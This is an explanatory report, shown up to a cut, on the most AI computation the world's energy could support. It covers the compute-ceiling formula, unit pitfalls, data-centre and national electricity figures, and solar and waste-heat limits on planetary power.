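# How much AI computation the world's energy supply could support

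## What the calculation is and what its terms mean

Training an AI model (adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well) and running it for users both require very large amounts of simple arithmetic, done on computer chips. Each step uses a little electrical energy, which leaves the chip as heat. Multiplying the amount of electricity AI could have by the amount of arithmetic a chip can do with each unit of it gives an upper bound, or ceiling, on the AI computation that the supply could support.

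The usual unit of AI computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of them a second, written as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Researchers do this calculation for different reasons. Forecasters of AI progress use it to estimate how much further AI can advance. The research group Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), set human constraints aside and estimated how many factors of ten lie between today's AI and the physical limits on software, chip technology and chip production. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projected the supply of AI chips to estimate how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality could exist by 2050, and concluded that computing power was unlikely to be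 the hard limit and that people's interest in having such systems mattered more. Sceptics have started from an assumed AI workforce and worked back to the hardware it would need. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) assumes a workforce of human-level AIs, each needing 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and calculates that it would require between 20 million and 2 billion chips in 2038, even if chips had by then become a hundred times as efficient as the H100.

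Growth economists want to know whether physics would stop AI from speeding up the world economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that fundamental physics allows 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year on Earth, enough for 10¹⁷ simulated workers, and treats this limit as too remote to matter this century. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of an economy that AI gradually automates, includes a cap of the same kind, set at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year.

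Energy planners are more immediately concerned with how much electricity data centres will use. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects that data centres' consumption will roughly double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. This is a projection of demand and doesn't estimate an upper limit on consumption.

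### The formula

Four numbers go into the ceiling:

compute ceiling = power budget × AI share × efficiency ÷ PUE

The power budget is the total continuous power, in watts, assumed to be available before any is allocated to AI. It might be the supply from one country's grid, the world's electricity, or all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The AI share is the fraction of that budget used for AI, including cooling. Efficiency is the number of operations that chips sustain in real work for each joule that reaches them. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Most of the difference between the two is used for cooling and power conversion.

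A watt is one joule per second, so watts times operations per joule gives operations per second. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) writes the core of the formula as C = f × P × η, where f is the share, P is the power and η is the efficiency. Sharma divides by PUE only when the starting figure is data-centre electricity.

If a data centre draws 100 megawatts and runs only AI, about 77 megawatts reach the computers at a PUE of 1.3, which Sharma gives as the industry average. If the chips sustain a round 10¹² FLOP per joule, the building's maximum is 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

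A number like that is hard to grasp, so writers often divide it by the operations per second of one human brain. Sharma's central value for a brain is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which makes the building equal to 7,700 brain-equivalents. Estimates for the brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the figure could be anywhere from 770 to 77,000. A brain-equivalent is a unit of measure, like horsepower, and does not imply that a mind is running.

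Most of the possible mistakes involve the efficiency figure, which means very little unless the number format is given. Chips can do arithmetic in formats of different lengths, such as 16-bit (FP16) and 4-bit (FP4), and an operation on shorter numbers takes less energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number's length, so the same physical limit on efficiency comes out sixteen times higher when counted in FP4 operations than in FP16 operations.

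Manufacturers also quote peak speeds, which real work does not reach. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts utilisation, the fraction of theoretical throughput that clusters of AI chips achieve in practice, at 45 to 55 percent. Other equipment in the data centre also draws power. *Transformative AGI by 2043* allows about 2 kilowatts for a 700-watt chip, after adding ancillary equipment and cooling and subtracting something for idle time. PUE covers the cooling but not the ordinary processors and network gear alongside the AI chips inside the computers, so the efficiency figure has to be lowered to account for their power.

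Sharma's working value for 2026, 10¹² FLOP per joule, already allows for cooling, but the estimate of what the world's data centres could do in 2024 also divides by a PUE of 1.3, so it deducts cooling twice. The overlap is 30 percent at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty in other inputs, some of which could be off by a factor of ten or more.

### Watts, terawatt-hours and yearly totals

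Power is a rate and energy is an amount. A one-kilowatt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. Energy statistics mostly come as amounts per year, in terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each), while the formula needs a rate. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing a terawatt-hour by 8,760 hours gives the conversion:

1 TWh a year ≈ 114 megawatts of continuous power

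By this rule the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts.

The calculation uses average power because power stations rarely run at their maximum output, called their capacity, all year. Litowitz and colleagues put United States capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts and its output in 2023 at 4,178 TWh, which is 477 gigawatts on average. Using capacity as the power budget would give a ceiling 2.6 times higher than actual output supports.

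A bigger discrepancy comes from confusing electricity with primary energy, which is energy as first captured or extracted, before conversion losses. A coal plant, for example, loses most of the heat it produces. According to Our World in Data, generating one kilowatt-hour of electricity takes about three kilowatt-hours of coal or two of gas, while a kilowatt-hour of solar electricity counts as just one kilowatt-hour of primary energy. World primary energy came to more than 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), and two-thirds of the energy supply ends up as waste heat. Six hundred exajoules a year is 19 terawatts, nearly six times the world's average electricity consumption. "10 percent of the world's energy" is therefore much more than "10 percent of the world's electricity", and writers on AI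 do not always make clear which one they mean.

Sharma's figure for present-day Earth multiplies primary energy, 2 × 10¹³ watts, by an efficiency per joule of electricity, to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s if all energy went to computing. That would require every joule in the world's coal, oil and gas to reach a chip as electricity. Fossil fuels are 86 percent of the supply, and at the conversion rates above, power stations would lose between half and two-thirds of the energy in the coal or gas they burned.

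The last conversion is between ceilings given as rates, in FLOP/s, and ceilings given as yearly totals. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a yearly total is some thirty million times the corresponding rate per second. *GATE*'s cap of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, for example, is roughly 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The 10¹⁷ workers in *Explosive growth from AI automation* come from dividing 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year by 10²³ FLOP a year for each brain. A reader who divided by a brain's rate per second instead would find tens of millions of times too many workers. The notation makes such mistakes more likely, since "FLOPS" usually means a rate and "FLOPs" a quantity. Even the appendix to *GATE* at one point gives an efficiency in FLOP per year where only FLOP per joule makes sense.

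### What "upper bound" can mean

The phrase "upper bound on AI computation" has at least three meanings, so two published bounds can differ by a factor of ten thousand and both be correct.

"Could support" can mean what physics permits. The best-known limit of this kind, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. By Forethought's rough conversion, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule on 8-bit numbers. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle do better. Physics also limits how much power people can use. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit", the point at which waste heat from human energy use brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, and stresses that efficiency cannot get around it. That is true of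 power, but more efficient chips would still do more computation for the same amount of heat. The limit is also very generous, because people would need to stop increasing their energy use long before the surface got that hot.

Maximum efficiency can mean the most that known technology could reach. Nearly all of today's chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, and Ho and colleagues estimated that it could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, some 200 times better than the H100. This is roughly 10,000 times lower than the Landauer figure. The estimate deliberately leaves out reversible, analogue and optical computing, so a new kind of hardware could exceed it without violating any law of nature. It is also less certain than the term "upper bound" suggests, because it is the middle of a wide probability distribution. Ho and colleagues read it as a 50 percent chance that CMOS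 progress stops by that point.

It can also mean what an economy would pay for. Ho and colleagues point out that as long as power stays expensive, a limit on operations per joule also limits how many operations a fixed budget can buy, however cheap chips become. At 2023 prices that limit was far off, because an H100 cost about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. The IEA notes that data-centre investment across the industry has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building depends on the returns lenders and investors expect.

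### A ceiling is not a forecast

The aim of finding the most computation possible encourages optimistic values for every factor in the formula, and multiplying those values compounds the optimism. If the values for the power budget, the AI share and the efficiency each have a one-in-ten chance of coming true, and the three are independent, the chance that all three come true is one in a thousand.

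The highest efficiency and the cheapest electricity may not be possible together. *GATE* estimates the most computation a dollar could buy by taking each separately and combining them, but notes that another bottleneck might limit computation before either is reached. *Transformative AGI by 2043* assumes that owners would run their chips for the most computation per second rather than per kilowatt-hour, which makes sense if the chip is the expensive part but gives up some efficiency. Assumptions about chips and energy compound, so *GATE*'s plausible range for its yearly cap on computation spans almost seven orders of magnitude, from 8.6 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The low end combines pessimistic assumptions about chips with today's energy use, and the high end combines optimistic ones with the planet's entire energy budget.

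Actual use can fall far below such a product. Litowitz and colleagues calculated that the electricity AI consumed in the United States in 2024, about 65 TWh, could have produced 44,500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads or writes) a day for every person on Earth. They estimated that people actually used 125. They conclude that hardware, not energy, was the constraint, but this does not quite follow, because AI had already consumed those 65 TWh. Training used perhaps 30 to 40 percent of that electricity, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from errors in the inputs, either a token count that was too low or a figure for energy per token that ignores idle machines.

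A ceiling can still rule out some growth paths. Sharma tests one on which the largest training runs grow tenfold every year until 2035. Even if the energy for them rose 100- to 1,000-fold, chips would need to reach 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, at or near the Landauer limit, so ordinary hardware could not follow that path. The ceiling gives no information about slower paths, so Sharma calls the exercise "calibration, not prediction".

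Any such ceiling depends on the chip efficiency it assumes, so one based on 2026 chips rises when better chips arrive. A ceiling in FLOP also limits only the number of arithmetic operations, and better algorithms can do more with the same number of operations. Researchers call the combination of computation and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute", and Forethought thinks software improvements alone could raise it by about twelve orders of magnitude.

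As a running example, suppose that AI uses 10 percent of the world's electricity, including cooling. That is the low end of the 10 to 30 percent that Forethought thinks AI chips could perhaps reach, and more than three times the share that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025. The figures in Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) imply that power stations generated about 31,700 TWh, a tenth more, so even the best-measured number in the formula depends a little on the source and on whether it counts electricity generated or consumed. With the AI share set at 0.1, the power budget, the efficiency and the PUE still need values, and the efficiency is by far the hardest to settle.

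## How much electricity data centres, nations and the world can supply

The world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.26 terawatts, so the 10 percent in the running example is 326 gigawatts. Data centres built for AI drew about 18 gigawatts that year. An estimate of how much AI the next few years could bring would use a much smaller power budget than 3.26 terawatts, and an estimate for the distant future might use a larger one. Humanity's total energy use is about four orders of magnitude greater than that of the largest AI site now running. The figures for national and world electricity are accurate to within about ten percent, but those for AI are much rougher.

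### AI sites and AI chips

The largest AI data centre now running, by power, is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers could draw 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI infers these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment or, when it knows which chips a site has, from the number of chips. It estimates that about 80 percent of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so either site could be the larger. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, presumably because its chips compute more per watt.

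These figures leave out cooling. Epoch AI estimates the power of a whole facility by multiplying them by a PUE at peak load of about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for most others. This brings New Carlisle to 1.24 gigawatts.

The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, whose computers should be able to draw 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the time Fairwater is complete. Growth may be slowing, but builders have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction may not yet have started on the site that will be the largest in mid-2028.

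Epoch AI estimates the power needed to run all AI chips from sales. It multiplies the number of each type of chip sold by the chip's rated power, then multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and power distribution. By this method, the chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including 12 for the chips themselves. The total is close to New York State's peak demand of 31 gigawatts.

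That total is now a year old. In July, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centres' power requirements had been roughly doubling every year. If that growth continued, AI chips would need about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

### Data centres now and in 2030

The IEA's first full report on AI and energy, published in April 2025, became the standard source for the data-centre industry. It estimated that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* uses the same baseline. The IEA projected that consumption would reach 945 TWh in 2030, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. That is an increase in average power from 47 gigawatts to 108.

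The IEA's 2026 report on the subject raised the projection to 950 TWh, after consumption grew 17 percent in 2025. The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects slightly more, roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, or an average of 114 gigawatts (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). This figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which starts from governments' existing and announced policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

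The IEA's projection of data centre electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed in a year and a half, despite heavy investment. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. Kauf (2026) explains in a set of IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, that shortages of energy equipment and chips are limiting what this money can build. Other forecasts have been less reliable. Brookings cited an estimate that data centres might use close to 1,050 TWh by 2026, but the IEA now expects them to use about that much in 2030.

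AI-focused data centres use about a third of the electricity that data centres consume. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA figures to put their 2025 consumption at 155 TWh, compared with 330 TWh for all other data centres, which handle email, video streaming, banking and so on. By 2030 the two are projected to be nearly equal, at 465 and 480 TWh. The average draw of AI-focused centres would therefore rise from about 18 gigawatts to 53.

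Tripling in five years means growth of about 25 percent a year. AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025, so the IEA's central projection implies that the growth rate will soon halve. Our World in Data notes that some critics consider the IEA one of the more conservative forecasters of AI demand.

Ostrovsky extends the recent trend and gets a much higher number, 100 gigawatts by 2030 for AI data centres in the United States alone. That figure is probably capacity, whereas the IEA's 53 gigawatts is average use, but this difference can't explain the whole gap. American data centres of every kind now use about 5 percent of the country's electricity, or 25 gigawatts, and the IEA expects them to add about 24 gigawatts by 2030. For both forecasts to come true, the AI sites would have to run at well under half their capacity. Reaching 100 gigawatts would also take more than forty sites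 the size of the finished New Carlisle, and the five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list total only 9 gigawatts before cooling. The IEA's figure looks closer to what builders can deliver by 2030, though most of the sites that will open in 2029 and 2030 are too new to be included in any count.

The forecasts are even harder to make because they depend on how people use AI. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Kauf calculates that the electricity that data centres use today could produce more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Growth on the projected scale therefore depends on uses that need more energy, such as AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Our World in Data gives about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and, citing the IEA, around 50 watt-hours for an agent's task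 that involves reasoning.

### National grids and the world

American power stations generated 4,178 TWh in 2023. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* reports that demand grew by 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. If generation grew at the same rates, it reached about 4,390 TWh in 2025, an average of 500 gigawatts. China consumed more than 9,500 TWh that year, an average of more than 1,080 gigawatts. The American figure is for generation and the Chinese one for consumption, so the true gap is slightly wider.

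The world generated an average of 3.63 terawatts of electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data, while customers consumed 3.26 terawatts. Power stations use some of the difference themselves, and power lines lose much of the rest. The running example uses consumption because a data centre can only compute with electricity that reaches it. Using generation instead would raise AI's 10 percent share from 326 gigawatts to 363.

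The table below uses the earlier figure of 19 terawatts for world primary energy. Our World in Data's figure for 2024, 177,000 TWh, is an average of 20 terawatts, but the difference is too small to matter here.

| Power budget | Power | Times the row above | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI site running (New Carlisle, November 2026) | 1.04 GW | – | Capacity, computers only |
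| Largest AI site under construction (Fairwater Wisconsin, 2028) | 2.26 GW | 2.2 | Capacity, computers only |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 30 GW | 13 | Capacity, whole facilities |
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 1.8 | Average use |
| United States electricity, 2025 | 500 GW | 9 | Average generation |
| Chinese electricity, 2025 | 1,080 GW | 2.2 | Average use |
| World electricity, 2025 | 3,260 GW | 3 | Average use |
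| World primary energy, 2025 | 19,000 GW | 5.8 | Average supply, before conversion losses |

The factor of 1.8 between AI chips and all data centres is too low because it compares the power AI chips could draw with the power data centres actually drew. Comparing average use for both gives a factor of 3.1. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is a larger power budget, thousands of times what people use.

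### Capacity, contracts and other sources of error

Solar power has the widest gap between capacity and average output. Developers worldwide added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, of which about three-quarters, or about 600 gigawatts, was solar, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025*. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts the rise in solar output that year at 600 TWh, an average of only 68 gigawatts. Using the added capacity as a power budget would therefore overstate the supply by a factor of nearly nine. Some of the panels began operating late in the year, but most of the gap comes from night, cloud and low sun.

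The gap is smaller for AI. If the chips behind Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts had run at full power throughout 2025, they would have used 263 TWh, or 1.7 times the IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres. Much of the difference arises because the 30 gigawatts is a year-end total, and a stock of chips that doubled during the year would have averaged about 22 gigawatts. Chips also draw less than their rated power much of the time, and some probably had no data centre to run in yet. The 155 TWh also excludes some AI work done in ordinary data centres.

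The size of a data centre's grid connection is an even rougher guide to how much electricity it uses. The IEA notes that data centres fill with servers gradually and that their owners often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first.

Treating all data-centre electricity as AI's would have overstated AI's consumption by a factor of 3.1 in 2025. In 2030 it would do so by a factor of only 2, if the IEA is right about the split between AI and other uses. Estimates of the total also differ. The Energy Institute, an industry body that publishes a yearly statistical review, gives an S&P Global estimate of 788 TWh for 2025, 60 percent above the IEA's. Our World in Data attributes half to two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes. The rest probably arises because S&P Global starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

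Announced capacity can be much further from what is running. OpenAI's Stargate programme should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but in April 2026 it had 0.3 gigawatts in operation, a thirtieth of that. The Abilene site in Texas, the only one then running, has since grown to 0.8 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity across all suppliers at the end of 2025.

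Proposals that have no builder yet are even weaker evidence. Developers have proposed 140 data centres in the United Kingdom that would together need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts (IET, *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*). Nobody expects all of them to be built. Epoch AI avoids this problem by listing a planned data centre only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished.

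People sometimes confuse electricity with primary energy, both in news reports and in calculations. The Star reported that data centres would use about 3 percent of "global energy" by 2030, but the IEA's figure was 3 percent of global electricity. That use, 945 TWh, is a little over half a percent of primary energy. The same mistake in the running example would give AI 1.9 terawatts instead of 326 gigawatts.

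A less obvious error is to treat a facility's power as if it all went to AI chips. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.5 between facility power and chip power, only about 130 of the running example's 326 gigawatts would reach the chips. PUE accounts for a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, and the other equipment inside the computers for the remaining factor of about two. Dividing facility power by PUE and then multiplying by a chip maker's operations per joule therefore overestimates computation by a factor of about two, before any allowance for utilisation.

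### What limits new supply before 2030

The main constraint on a single site is the wait for a grid connection. The utility must check that its network can carry the load, obtain large transformers and sometimes build a new transmission line. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with a timeline of up to six years. A data centre can be ready in less than two years.

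Developers have tried to avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas. This can be quick. Ostrovsky, for example, cites a 140-megawatt data centre that the AI company xAI brought online in 122 days with gas turbines. Developers in the United States plan 47 gigawatts of on-site gas power, but the IEA's satellite tracking indicates that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building.

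The IEA calculates that developers of on-site power also have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the demand they mean to serve. They need the extra capacity because the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and a site without grid backup needs spare generators for when one fails. Batteries can smooth the swings, but they don't add energy. The 47 gigawatts of planned projects would therefore support only 28 to 36 gigawatts of data centres, even if developers built every one.

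Data centres that plan to generate their own power from gas face a shortage of turbines, orders for which rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site generation will be faster than connecting to the grid for large numbers of data centres. It expects on-site gas to supply them with about 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

A single data centre may also come to need more power than any one US power station can supply. The largest station has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, while Ostrovsky estimates that training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Companies could avoid this limit by connecting several data centres with fibre-optic cable and training one model across all of them.

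The supply of AI chips may limit computation more than electricity does. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data, and expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Kauf's list of bottlenecks also includes advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. While chips are this scarce, extra power stations would not add much computation.

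Nuclear power is unlikely to help before 2030. Data-centre operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Most of these agreements depend on the reactors being built.

National grids are growing at very different rates. The IEA expects yearly consumption in the United States to rise by a little over 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or 48 gigawatts on average, with about half of that going to data centres. China's consumption should rise by 520 TWh in each of those years, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

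The American grid could support more data centres than its growth implies, because engineers size a grid for the few hours in the year when demand is highest. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres partly shut down in those hours, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, the grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare. That cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The spare power would be three times what the IEA expects American data centres to add by 2030, and it would require no new power stations, though existing ones would burn more fuel. Ostrovsky concedes that the shutdowns can't be easy, since data centres would otherwise already be doing them.

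The world's electricity supply is growing quickly compared with what AI now uses. The IEA expects consumption to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, which adds 126 gigawatts of average power every year, more than twice what all data centres drew in 2025. Supplying the running example would take all of that growth for two and a half years. The location of the power matters more to builders than the total, because data centres cluster. They already use more than a quarter of the electricity in Virginia, and surplus power in western China can't be used there.

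World electricity is forecast to reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, an average of 3.84 terawatts, which would raise the running example's 10 percent to 384 gigawatts. Primary energy is growing more slowly. It grew 1.7 percent in 2025, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy*. Five years at that rate would add 9 percent, while the IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple.

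## How much power the Earth's sunlight and waste heat allow

Supplying hundreds of times more power than today's 19 terawatts of primary energy would require sunlight or nuclear fuel. The size of the Earth and the efficiency of solar panels limit how much electricity sunlight can provide. Heat limits the use of nuclear fuel, because almost all the energy that people release ends up warming the planet, which must get hotter to radiate the extra energy into space.

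### From sunlight to electricity

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. The Earth intercepts as much of it as a flat disc of the same radius would, which comes to:

1,361 W/m² × π × (6,371,000 m)² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W

UCAR, an atmospheric research consortium, gives the same total, 174 petawatts (a petawatt, or PW, is 1,000 terawatts). Human energy use is about 0.01 percent of that total.

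The Earth's surface has four times the area of that disc, so sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over day, night and all latitudes. Clouds, dust, snow and the surface reflect about 100 watts of this into space, according to Astronomy's *Earth’s energy budget is out of balance*, and the atmosphere absorbs roughly a quarter of the rest. That leaves about 180 watts per square metre for the land and sea, or 92 PW in total. Land makes up 29 percent of the surface, so it receives about 27 PW.

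Solar panels convert only part of this into electricity. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, a 2026 essay on how quickly an automated economy could expand its energy supply, assumes panels that convert 25 percent of sunlight under test conditions and lose a fifth of their output to dust, heat and wiring. It estimates that such panels could produce 6 PW if they covered all land. This is slightly too high because the essay assumes that all land receives as much sunlight as a sunny site, 200 watts per square metre. At the planetary average of 180 watts, the same panels would produce 5.3 PW.

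People also need land for farms, forests and cities. About a third of the Earth's land is desert, according to Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), a blog that estimated how large a civilisation the Earth's sunlight could support. Solar panels covering all of this desert would produce about 2 PW, but they would take up an area five times the size of the United States.

| Stage | Power | Multiple of today's primary energy |
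|---|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 174 PW | 9,200 |
| Left after reflection into space | 122 PW | 6,400 |
| Left after absorption by the atmosphere | 92 PW | 4,800 |
| Sunlight on land | 27 PW | 1,400 |
| Electricity from panels on all land | 5.3 PW | 280 |
| Electricity from panels on all deserts | 2 PW | 100 |

The last two rows are amounts of electricity, so for AI it is fairer to compare them with the 3.26 terawatts of electricity that the world consumes. Panels on all deserts would produce about 600 times as much. The running example's 10 percent share would then be about 200 terawatts, compared with 326 gigawatts at today's consumption.

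No other renewable source is nearly as large as sunlight. *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) gives rough figures of 10¹³ watts for heat from the Earth's interior and 10¹² watts for the tides, both below the world's current energy use. The circulation of the air and oceans carries around 10¹⁵ watts, or 1 PW, but wind turbines could extract only part of that.

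Some materials might run short before land. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates that its panels and the equipment around them would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, and of tin near 1 PW. Iodine could also come from seawater, and other panel designs might avoid caesium. Copper looks like a bigger problem than the essay suggests. In the essay, copper runs short only once panels cover most of the land, but its table lists a need for 5,269 million tonnes at 6 PW and world resources of 1,500 million tonnes. At that rate, copper would run out at 1.7 PW, with less than a third of the land covered, unless aluminium replaced some of it.

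### Forethought's factor of 3,000

Forethought estimates that chip production on Earth could grow by up to about five orders of magnitude. In this estimate, AI's share of electricity rises about 100-fold, and solar power increases the economy's "energy capture" by around 3,000 times.

If energy capture means primary energy, 3,000 times today's level is 57 PW, twice the sunlight that falls on land. Panels covering all land and ocean would have to convert 62 percent of the light that reached them. Reflective Disequilibrium reports that the best laboratory cells in 2020 converted 39 percent of ordinary sunlight and 47 percent of concentrated sunlight. Stacking layers that each absorb different colours can raise efficiency, but the theoretical maximum for three layers is 56 percent.

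The 3,000-fold figure is much more reasonable as a multiple of today's electricity. That reading also fits Forethought's calculation, which multiplies the figure by AI's share of electricity. Three thousand times today's electricity is 9.8 PW. Panels on land could supply that if they converted 37 percent of the sunlight, as could panels like those in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* if they covered just over half the planet. On land alone, the latter panels would supply about 1,600 times today's electricity. Replacing 3,000 with 1,600 lowers Forethought's total from 300,000-fold to 160,000-fold, which still rounds to five orders of magnitude.

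Reflective Disequilibrium estimates that covering the whole Earth with the best laboratory solar cells would supply about 1,000 times today's energy use. It divides the incoming sunlight by four to allow for clouds, the atmosphere and the angle of the Earth's surface. This deduction is too large, because clouds and air remove only about half the sunlight, and the angle spreads it over more ground without reducing the total. But the estimate also assumes much better panels than people could install over whole oceans. The two differences roughly cancel, since panels with an overall efficiency of 20 percent would produce 18 PW from the planet's 92 PW of sunlight, or 970 times today's primary energy use.

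### Why heat is a separate limit

Using coal, oil, gas or uranium adds heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed underground. Fusing hydrogen from seawater would also add heat. This warming is separate from the greenhouse effect and would continue even if energy production emitted no carbon dioxide.

Waste heat warms the Earth very little today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that human energy use releases 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre. The heat from all the world's data centres is about 0.0001 watts per square metre. The running example's 326 gigawatts would raise that to 0.0006 watts per square metre, so heat is no reason to reject a budget of that size.

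In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) nevertheless argue that the planet's capacity to absorb heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. They warn that the climate could change abruptly instead of warming in proportion to the heat. That is possible, but heat from data centres would have to grow about 25,000-fold just to match today's greenhouse effect. Zhu and Zhu also suggest that AI could offset its own heat by reducing waste elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for ships. Such savings could never exceed the 19 terawatts that people now use, which is little more than 1 percent of the heat at which this limit begins to matter.

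Solar panels, by contrast, leave the planet's total heat about the same, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. The electricity they generate turns into heat inside a computer instead, perhaps on another continent. Panels do add some heat, because they are dark and absorb some sunlight that the ground would have reflected back into space.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that even perfectly black solar panels would add only 30 percent as much heat as fuel for the same energy, because the Earth would otherwise reflect only 30 percent of the sunlight they absorb. This assumes that the panels turn all the sunlight they absorb into useful energy. Real panels convert only about a fifth of it, so they need a larger area to supply the same energy, and their darkness adds more heat.

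If desert sand reflects 35 percent of sunlight and panels reflect 10 percent, panels receiving 200 watts per square metre would absorb an extra 50 watts to produce 40 watts of electricity. Panels on all deserts would then add around 2.5 PW of heat for 2 PW of electricity, or somewhat less, because clouds and air absorb part of what the sand reflects. Solar power would still be the better choice, because coal plants would release about 6 PW of heat for the same electricity and gas plants about 4 PW. Panels would add less heat over dark sea or forest, where they change the reflectivity much less. Reflective Disequilibrium suggests making other surfaces brighter to compensate.

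### What GATE's 1 percent would do to the climate

*GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, limits computation partly because of heat. It assumes that computing can use at most 1 percent of the energy that the Earth gives off. That limit is 5 × 10²² joules a year, or a steady 1.6 × 10¹⁵ watts (1.6 PW), which is about 80 times today's primary energy use and nearly 5,000 times the running example. It also roughly equals Halloy and colleagues' estimate of the power that drives the world's winds and ocean currents.

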